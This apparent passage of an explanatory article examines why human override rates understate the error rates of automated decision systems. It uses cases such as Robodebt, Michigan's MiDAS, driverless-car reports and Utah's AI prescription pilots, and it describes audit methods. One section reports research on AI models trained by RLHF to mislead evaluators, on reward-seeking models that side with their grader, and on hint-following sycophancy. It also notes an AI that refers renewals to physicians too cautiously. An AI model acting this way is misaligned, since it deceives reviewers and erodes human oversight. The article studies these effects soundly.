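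Early research on baseball's 2026 challenge system, which Almog and colleagues cite, also finds that umpires adjust their calls during games. The challenge statistics therefore come from umpires who know their calls can be challenged, and who may make errors at a different rate than they would without challenges.

### Reviewers with targets and reviewers who fear blame

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before deciding can lower the override rate by agreeing with it, and an employer can encourage this by setting a target. The plaintiffs in the Lokken case allege that UnitedHealth required staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length its algorithm forecast. UnitedHealth denies this. If such a target applied to each patient, staff could depart from a 20-day forecast by only about five hours, and overrides would almost disappear, however inaccurate the forecasts were. If the target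 applied to the average, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

Requiring a minimum number of overrides can do more harm than setting a maximum. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of yes-or-no decisions, and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors and overturn 1% of the right decisions. Their override rate is about 2.2%, and after review about 1.8% of people get the wrong answer. An employer worried about rubber-stamping now demands an override rate of at least 5%. If the reviewers get no better at finding errors, they can meet the target only by overturning more right decisions. The share of people who get the wrong answer rises to 4.6%, more than twice the 2% there would be without review.

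A 1% ceiling on overrides would do less damage in this example. If reviewers cut justified and unjustified overrides in the same proportion, about 1.9% of people would get the wrong answer. The damage would be greater if the system made more errors, because reviewers would give up more justified overrides.

Fear of blame can raise or lower the override rate. Almog and colleagues cite a study by Albright in which a lenient bail recommendation changed judges' decisions even though the information about risk stayed the same. One explanation is that the recommendation protects the judge's reputation if the defendant later commits a crime. Judges with that motive would override lenient recommendations less often, whether or not the recommendations were right.

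Some people would rather not seem dependent on a machine. In an experiment that Almog and colleagues describe, workers used AI less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their performance got worse. If a hospital monitors how often its doctors agree with an AI, they might therefore override it more often and make less accurate decisions.

### Insurers that concede appeals

When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask it to. There is no outside review if the insurer reverses the denial. The Inspector General whose office audited these insurers has suggested that automatic outside review may lead them to reverse more denials.

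An insurer could greatly raise its reversal rate by conceding appeals that are too expensive to fight. Suppose patients appeal 100 denials, of which 50 were wrong. An insurer that judged every appeal correctly would overturn those 50 and send the other 50 to the outside reviewer. If it also conceded 40 sound denials because the staff time to defend them would cost more than the care, its reversal rate would rise from 50% to 90% with no change in the accuracy of its original decisions.

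The suggestion is plausible, but it can't explain why the same insurers overturned 95% of appealed nursing-facility denials and only 36% of those for long-term care hospitals, since outside review applies to both. Long-term hospital care usually costs more, so insurers would have more reason to defend those denials. They may also have made fewer mistakes in them, and the reversal rates are consistent with either explanation.

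Conceding an appeal helps the patient who filed it. It also lets the insurer avoid an outside ruling on the reason for the denial, so the insurer can keep refusing similar requests from patients who don't appeal.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme, shows how long an institution can keep losing individual cases without correcting the underlying error. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated process to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It compared recipients' annual income in tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight. When people did not supply payslips or other details, the system often spread their annual income evenly over the year.

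This produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Her A$26,000 in earnings averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. The system would treat her as having earned that amount each fortnight while she was on benefits, and bill her for the supposed overpayment.

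Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions, and its members repeatedly set aside debts based on averaging. One member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled in 2017 that averaging did not prove that a person owed anything. The government did not contest these rulings, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, criticised how the government handled the rulings.

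The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. A government appeal would have gone to a higher level that published its reasons, and a public ruling against averaging could have affected every similar debt. Instead, the government accepted each loss and cancelled or recalculated that person's debt, and other people in the same position had no way to learn about the ruling.

A high reversal rate at the tribunal therefore put little pressure on the scheme. Reversals per decision stayed low because most people never appealed. More of them would probably have appealed if they had known how others' cases ended. In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had raised more than A$1.7 billion in such debts against about 433,000 people.

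Anyone who read the reasons for a few of the tribunal's reversals could have found the fault behind all these debts.

### Disengagement reports for driverless cars

California required companies testing driverless cars on public roads to report something close to an override rate. Each year, they listed their "disengagements", the times a car left autonomous mode. People often ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

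Under the state's definition, companies had to report a disengagement only if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. A driver taking over to park for lunch did not count. If the technology had not failed, somebody had to judge whether the takeover had been necessary for safety.

In its first report, which covered September 2014 to November 2015, Google said that drivers switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It reported 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, including 69 in which the driver took over for safety. When engineers simulated what would have happened without the driver's intervention, the car touched another object in 13 cases.

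Those counts give very different rates for the same driving. The cars went about 1,200 miles per reported disengagement, 6,100 miles per safety takeover and 33,000 miles per simulated collision. The last figure comes closest to an error rate, because it excludes takeovers that didn't prevent a collision. But it depends on a simulator that Google built itself, and on correctly predicting how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted.

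A company's rate of disengagements, or human takeovers, can depend as much on where it drives as on how good its software is. Suppose its cars average one disengagement every 10,000 miles on motorways and one every 500 miles in a city. If the company drives 90,000 motorway miles and 10,000 city miles, it reports 29 disengagements, or about one every 3,400 miles. If it splits the same distance equally between the two, it reports 105, or about one every 950 miles. The extra city driving makes the same cars look more than three times worse.

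A company under pressure to report a low rate could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. Telling them to intervene at the first doubt would be safer but would raise the rate.

The reports also covered only part of the industry. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, but the reports left out simulated testing and cars operating under deployment permits, which allow use outside a testing programme. If a company moved its most reliable cars from testing to deployment, the remaining test fleet could have a higher disengagement rate even though none of its cars had got worse.

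In December 2025, California regulators proposed replacing annual disengagement reports with incident-based reporting, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In a background paper for a June hearing, the California State Assembly (2026) described the changes as the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

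Companies must now report system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. When it proposed the rules, the DMV also planned to collect the notices that police issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Most of these events don't depend on a test driver's decision to take over, so companies can't change the figures just by giving drivers different instructions.

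The new figures still need interpretation, because a car that brakes hard for a child in the road has done the right thing, and city driving will probably involve more hard braking than motorway driving.

### AI systems trained on approval

People and companies adapt to a rate because they want something, but an AI system can adapt through training without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and a second model learns to predict those ratings. The language model is then trained to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

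Raters usually give good ratings to answers that are right or merely seem right. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and raters reject 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. They reject 10.5% of answers overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters catch only 30% of them, the rejection rate falls to 7.5%. It would also fall to 7.5% if training cut the error rate to about 4.5% and raters rejected the same shares of right and wrong answers as before. A developer who sees only the ratings can't tell which of these happened.

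Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models, far weaker than today's, to answer questions about long texts and write short programs. Evaluators then had three minutes for each question and ten for each program to judge answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The middle columns below cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

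| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings for the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, trained on two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The share of incorrect programs that evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52%, even though they spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training and ran slightly more tests.

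The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose these tests because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. The test results agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other, yet training on them made wrong programs harder to catch.

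When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators much less often. This suggests that the flaw was in the training signal, not in reinforcement learning itself. But developers often use human ratings because they have no easy way to check whether an answer is correct. The evaluators also worked under tight time limits and might have caught more errors with more time.

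An organisation that measured its reviewers' catch rate before such training could not safely reuse that figure afterwards. The old rate would be too high, so the Rogan–Gladen correction would make the trained model look more accurate than it was.

Checking answers automatically doesn't remove the risk. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in which language models learned to overstate their confidence in their answers. In some experiments, a hidden fault of this kind became more common while the model's ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved.

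### Models that side with their grader

A model trained on approval may also learn to respond to what it predicts a grader (the automated process that scores its output) will reward. This behaviour, called reward-seeking, is hard to detect because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model acts the same way as a model that does what they want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

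They used versions saved at different points during the training of OpenAI's o3 model, from a run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it predicted the grader would favor.

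Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend, on average, across 14 coding tests where the disagreements concerned harmless matters such as programming style. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When two authorities other than graders disagreed, the models' choices changed much less during training. This suggests that the models had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just to any stated preference.

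The versions tested had no safety training, so the results do not show that o3 behaved this way after its release. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the work on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training has this effect.

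If a model does respond to its grader in this way, the override rate for its reviewed decisions may be a poor guide to its other decisions. Human reviewers might reject few of its answers because it has learned to produce what they reward, and it could behave differently when its input suggests that nobody will check the work. Selecting only some decisions for review would then affect how the model behaves, as well as which of its decisions people see.

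Researchers are trying to explain why training spreads traits that nobody set out to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology. Provided the definition of the trait stays fixed, the change in how common it is after a training step is:

change in trait = covariance between the trait and how much training boosts each answer

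A trait therefore becomes more common if the answers that have it tend to gain probability, even if the trait isn't why they were rewarded. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers sound confident. Raters approve 30 of those 40, and 30 of the other 60. A training step makes approved answers 1.2 times as likely and rejected answers 0.7 times as likely. Confident answers then make up 43% of the total (30 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.7), up from 40%, although the raters may have cared only about accuracy.

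Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. Following hints had often led to correct answers, so rewarding correct answers also trained the model to agree with the user.

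If a reviewer suggested an answer to such a model, it would agree with her, and she would have little reason to override it. The override rate would fall most in cases where her suggestion was wrong, because the model's answer would no longer contradict it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a related mathematical framework. The framework is intended to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait directly.

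Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training covers a wider range of tasks. A habit that works on only one kind of task isn't rewarded on the others, whereas working out what the grader rewards can raise scores on all of them. This is still a hypothesis, but if true, it would complicate the common practice of training a model on more varied situations when it has learned the wrong goal. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will keep scoring well.

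## How can the true error rate be found?

The most direct way to estimate an AI system's error rate is to pick some of its decisions at random and check each one carefully. An organisation can also re-examine every decision, plant known errors to test its reviewers, compare two reviewers' findings, or wait for outcomes. All of these take more effort than counting overrides, because someone has to work out which decisions were right.

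### Random audits

In a random audit, auditors choose decisions by chance, so complaints and reviewers' hunches don't affect which ones they check. The Inspector General checked about 250 insurance denials this way.

Auditors need large samples to measure rare errors. If the true error rate were 3%, they would still have about a 5% chance of checking 100 decisions and finding no errors (0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times). Finding none therefore makes an error rate above 3% unlikely, but 1% or 2% remains possible. Under the statistical rule of three, auditors who find no errors in n checks can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

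When auditors do find errors, the margin of error is roughly 2√(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the error rate and n is the number of files checked. At an error rate of 10%, checking 100 files gives a margin of 6 percentage points either way, 400 gives 3 and 1,600 gives 1.5. At 45 minutes a file, checking 400 would take 300 hours. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so a sample of 400 is about as precise for a million decisions as for 10,000.

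Auditors can check a larger share of some kinds of decision than of others if they adjust for it afterwards. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials and 9,000 approvals. Auditors check 200 of each and find 30 wrong denials (15%) and 4 wrong approvals (2%). Pooling the 400 files gives an error rate of 8.5%, which is far too high because denials make up half of the audited files but only a tenth of all decisions. Weighting each group by its real size gives 3.3%. That is an estimated 150 or so wrong denials and about 180 wrong approvals, and no patient would have appealed the approvals.

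Auditors should reach their own decision before they see the system's. Otherwise automation bias can affect them as it affects reviewers. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and auditors who have seen its answers miss 40% of the errors, they will report an error rate of 6%.

Blind audits have a different problem because careful experts often disagree. If auditors differ from the system on 12% of files and from each other on 8%, much of the 12% may be ordinary disagreement over close cases. A third auditor can settle the disputed files without knowing which answer came from the system. This adds to the cost and still requires an agreed standard for what counts as wrong.

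### The veterans' board and its 94% accuracy

A random sample is not much use if the auditors miss the errors in it. Judges at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals decide disputes over benefits such as disability payments. The Board had staff attorneys check a random 5–10% of the judges' draft decisions. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied this programme using records of nearly 600,000 cases.

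The Board reported an accuracy rate of 94% for 2018, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR. Yet the court above the Board sent back most of the decisions that veterans appealed.

Both figures could be correct. The Board issued 85,288 decisions in 2018, so a 6% error rate would mean about 5,100 flawed ones. If veterans had appealed 5% of all decisions and the court had sent back three-quarters of those, it would have sent back about 3,200, well below the number of flawed decisions.

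The random selection provides a better test. Ho and colleagues found that the checks had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. If the attorneys had found every error that mattered to the court, and the judges had corrected them, the court would have sent back almost none of the checked cases. The attorneys must therefore have missed many of those errors, or the judges must have left them in.

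The accuracy target may have been to blame, because every error the attorneys flagged lowered the accuracy score the Board reported. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the target worked against correcting errors. In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress and other overseers with "the appearance of accuracy". Ames had run the Board's quality review office. The attorneys also worked from the judge's draft, so they knew the judge's decision when they checked it.

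The court's figure was probably too high for the Board's decisions as a whole, because veterans with weak grounds had less reason to appeal. The Board's figure seems more misleading, because the Board presented it as covering all decisions and its checks didn't measurably reduce reversals. By the court's standard, the true error rate was probably between the two figures. The records studied end in 2016, though, so they can't be used to test the 2018 figure directly.

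The measured error rate depends heavily on the standard used to judge decisions. The court may send a case back because the Board explained its decision poorly, even if the veteran would lose again. But *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that the Board understated its accuracy.

### Re-examining every decision in Michigan

Checking every decision removes sampling error, but it is slow and expensive. Michigan's unemployment agency had to do it after using software called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015.

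Michigan first re-examined 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). It then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part, and published partial results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

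| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

The 93% error rate covers only the first row, though it is often given as the rate for the whole system, as in a University of Michigan explainer (2024). If the staff-assisted cases still awaiting review resembled those in the second row, about 68% of all findings were wrong.

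Staff involvement may have reduced errors by less than the table suggests. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so they may have handled cases with stronger evidence of fraud. Even with their involvement, nearly half of the findings were overturned.

In 72% of the staff-assisted reversals, the agency had made the error by averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, which closely resembled the fault in Robodebt. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

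The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly wage records, which were often hard to obtain. A reversal therefore meant the agency could not prove fraud, and some of the people cleared may have committed it. In another 22.5% of the reversals, the agency relied on information it received only after the original decision. Not counting those reversals as errors would lower the error rate for staff-assisted cases from 47.5% to about 37%, though the agency arguably should have gathered the information before accusing anyone.

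Appeals had suggested about the same error rate as the first review. In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When almost every decision is wrong, appealed decisions can't be much worse than the rest. But nobody could have inferred the error rate from the appeals alone, since Medicare Advantage had a similarly high reversal rate in 2019 and a far lower error rate.

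The people who never appealed gained most from the full review. In August 2017 the state announced that it had re-examined more than 62,000 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017). The number of penalties re-examined is larger than the number of cases MiDAS originally flagged, so the state seems to have widened its review or counted cases differently. Many people may not have known that they could appeal, since the auditor also found that the agency had failed to notify them properly in 2014.

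The review did not finish until two years after the agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone. It also covered only findings of fraud, so it could not show how much real fraud MiDAS had missed.

### Planting errors

Airports test their baggage screeners with fake threats, a technique called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener finds out immediately afterwards that the threat was fake. Because the airport has a record of every fake, it can calculate the share that each screener catches.

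An insurer could do the same by slipping 100 denials it knows to be wrong into its nurses' work and withdrawing them before any letters go out. If the nurses overturn 60, their measured catch rate is 60%. The insurer can use that in the correction formula for turning an override rate into an error rate, but the formula also needs the false-override rate. A simpler version uses a blind check of the overrides instead:

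error rate = override rate × share of overrides that are right / catch rate

Suppose the nurses override 4% of the system's real denials, and a blind check finds that three-quarters of those overrides were right. The nurses caught errors in 3% of denials. Since they catch 60% of errors, the error rate among denials is 3% divided by 0.6, or 5%. A test with 100 planted errors has a margin of about 10 percentage points, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70% and the error rate from about 4.3% to 6%.

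The bigger risk is that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. If the nurses catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the true error rate is 10%, twice the estimate. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, particularly if the same ones are reused. Errors that earlier audits found in the system's own decisions make better test cases than invented ones.

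Planting too many errors can also make reviewers unusually alert. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. An insurer that plants an error in every tenth file may therefore measure a higher catch rate than its nurses achieve in ordinary work. Planting one in every 200 files would be more realistic, but the nurses would have to review 20,000 files to see 100 planted errors. Anthropic's planted-command experiment avoided this problem by showing each tester only one dangerous command, which is partly why it needed more than 1,000 testers.

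### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who check the same decisions independently can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, which suggests that she finds about half of all errors. Her 30 would then be half of the total, making 60:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

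Together they found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark a first catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the second. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and the true number of errors could easily be anything from 50 to 70.

The method works without an answer key, but it requires two full reviews and a way to confirm that the reported errors are real. It underestimates the total when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If another 25 errors could be found only by calling the patient, and neither reviewer makes calls, the estimate stays at 60 although the total is 85.

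The estimate is also too low if some errors are harder to see than others, because both reviewers tend to catch the same obvious ones. Suppose a system has made 50 obvious errors, of which each reviewer catches 80%, and 50 subtle ones, of which each catches 20%. Each reviewer finds 50 errors, and they have 34 in common. The formula gives a total of about 74 errors, when there are really 100.

A second AI model would be a cheap second reviewer, but if it was trained on much the same data as the system under review, it may make the same mistakes. An organisation can make shared mistakes less likely by choosing reviewers with different information, such as one who reads the file and one who interviews the patient. But if one reviewer looked for medical errors and the other for billing errors, they would have few findings in common, and the estimate would be too high.

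### Correcting for partial checking

Organisations often check the decisions that reviewers overrode more closely than those the reviewers upheld. Medical researchers face the same problem with diagnostic tests, because doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a positive result than after a negative one. If researchers count only patients who had a biopsy, they leave out many sick people whom the test missed, and the test looks better at detecting disease than it is. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method of correcting for this in 1983.

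The correction estimates an error rate within each group and applies it to every decision in that group, checked or not. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 AI decisions, and auditors later check half of the decisions the reviewers overrode and a twentieth of those they upheld.

| | Reviewers overrode | Reviewers upheld |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 500 | 9,500 |
| Decisions the auditors checked | 250 | 475 |
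| AI was wrong, among those checked | 150 (60%) | 19 (4%) |
| AI was wrong, estimated for the whole group | 300 | 380 |

In the checked files alone, the AI was wrong in 169 of 725 cases (23%), and reviewers had caught 150 of those errors (89%). After the correction, the estimated error rate is 6.8%. The estimated catch rate falls to 44%, because each error among the upheld files represents 20 in the whole group.

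For the same reason, the result depends heavily on those 19 errors. Given sampling error, the reviewers could have missed between about 230 and 590 errors, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 34% to 57%. Checking more of the upheld decisions would narrow this range much faster than checking more overrides.

The correction assumes that, within each group, whether auditors checked a decision was unrelated to whether it was wrong. Auditors can check more of some kinds of decision, such as high-cost claims, if they record this and calculate the error rate for each kind separately. If they picked files that looked suspicious, they can't correct for that unless they recorded what made the files look suspicious. The method can't correct appeal statistics, because patients' reasons for appealing or not appealing mostly go unrecorded.

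### Waiting for outcomes

Some decisions eventually prove right or wrong without an auditor. A borrower repays a loan or defaults, and a patient recovers or gets worse. Outcomes can reveal mistakes that every reviewer shared, but they may take months or years to appear, and by then the organisation may have replaced the system.

Outcomes are also missing for many decisions, such as when a judge jails a defendant instead of granting bail. An organisation can fill part of the gap by reversing a few decisions at random. A lender might grant loans to 200 applicants chosen at random from those its system refused, then see how many repay, accepting any losses on the bad loans. But a court could not ethically jail people at random to gather data, and a hospital could not ethically withhold treatment it believes a patient needs.

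The results still have to be judged against a standard for what counts as an error. If 150 of the 200 borrowers repay, a lender that loses money whenever more than 5% of its borrowers default would have been right to refuse the 200 as a group, even though the system may seem to have been wrong about three-quarters of them.

### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how much these methods could add to an override count. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began letting an AI system prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system assesses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. It does not cover severe acne.

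For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500 or so, the AI issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards, every day. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

Suppose the physicians override none of the first 100 prescriptions. If they would have caught every error, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3%. If they catch only half of the errors, the limit doubles to about 6%, because a 6% error rate would then lead to as many overrides as a 3% rate with perfect reviewers. In general, the limit is 3% divided by the catch rate. With a catch rate of 13.6%, as among the coding testers who met a dangerous command, the limit would be about 22%.

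Zero overrides would also be slightly suspicious. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real-world cases. If physicians in the pilot disagreed with 4% of recommendations, the chance of no overrides in 100 prescriptions would be about 2%. If they disagreed with 3%, it would be about 5%. Zero overrides might mean that the system had improved, that the patients were easier to treat, or that the physicians were checking less carefully than the earlier clinicians.

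Utah could measure how often physicians catch the AI's errors by adding invented patients to the cases they review, with recommended treatments that are clearly wrong, such as a retinoid cream for someone who is pregnant. If physicians caught 40 of 50 such errors, their catch rate would be about 80%, and the upper limit on the AI's error rate after 100 reviews with no errors found would be about 3.8%. The state could also have some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation.

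Second opinions need care, as Utah's earlier pilot shows. In that pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second physician then reviewed the other 9%, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

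Reviewing only the cases where the first physician disagreed with the AI can raise the agreement rate but cannot lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 91 of every 100 cases where the first physician agreed with the AI, and had disagreed with the AI in 5 of them, both physicians would have agreed with it in only 86. The physicians also worked for the company, though the state has begun an independent review.

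Errors in the other direction were more common in the renewal pilot. The AI referred 28% of requests to a physician instead of recommending renewal, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page also describes how serious the disagreements were, which an override rate doesn't show. Early in the pilot, Doctronic rated none of the reported disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk".

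In the acne pilot's second stage, 500 reviews with no errors would reduce the upper limit on the error rate to 0.6% if reviewers catch every error, or 1.2% if they catch half. This assumes that Nolla Health doesn't change the software and that later patients resemble earlier ones. The third stage would detect a sudden problem much less reliably. If the weekly sample were 20 prescriptions and an update raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, a given week's sample would have a 64% chance of containing an error. Reviewers who catch half of the errors would have only a 40% chance of finding one.

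Physicians who review the same photographs as the AI may also make the same mistakes, since a photograph might not show, for example, that a rash isn't acne. Examining a random sample of patients in person would help, as would tracking patients' progress. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins, that those who don't improve are moved to a clinician, and that the company sends the state monthly reports of patient numbers and outcomes. But acne can clear up despite a poorly chosen cream or persist despite a good one, and patients who give up on the app may stop reporting their progress.

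The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla Health share anonymised patient data with outside auditors vetted by the state for "statistical validation".

A weekly sample can give a good estimate of how often the AI is wrong, but it does not protect patients whose prescriptions nobody checked. Under a draft law that Utah published in November 2026, checking a sample of outputs, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

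### What to publish beside an override rate

Utah's draft also excludes reviews by clinicians who have too many outputs, too little time or too little information, and arrangements in which an output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it. These conditions affect the catch rate, so readers need to know about them. An organisation that publishes an override rate should publish the following with it:

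- the number of decisions the system made, the number people reviewed and the number they overrode, with approvals and refusals counted separately;
- the number of appeals and reversals, and whether people were told how to appeal;
- how decisions reached a reviewer, whether by chance, by a rule, by complaint or because someone found them suspicious;
- how many decisions each reviewer handles in a day, the typical time spent on each, and whether reviewers see the system's answer before forming their own;
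- how many errors the organisation planted, how many the reviewers caught, and where the planted errors came from;
- the share of overrides that a blind second reviewer considered right;
- the result of a random audit that includes decisions nobody questioned, with the sample size, the margin of error and the standard for calling a decision wrong;
- how serious the errors were, and whether several had the same cause;
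- the dates of any changes to the software, the reviewers' instructions or their targets.
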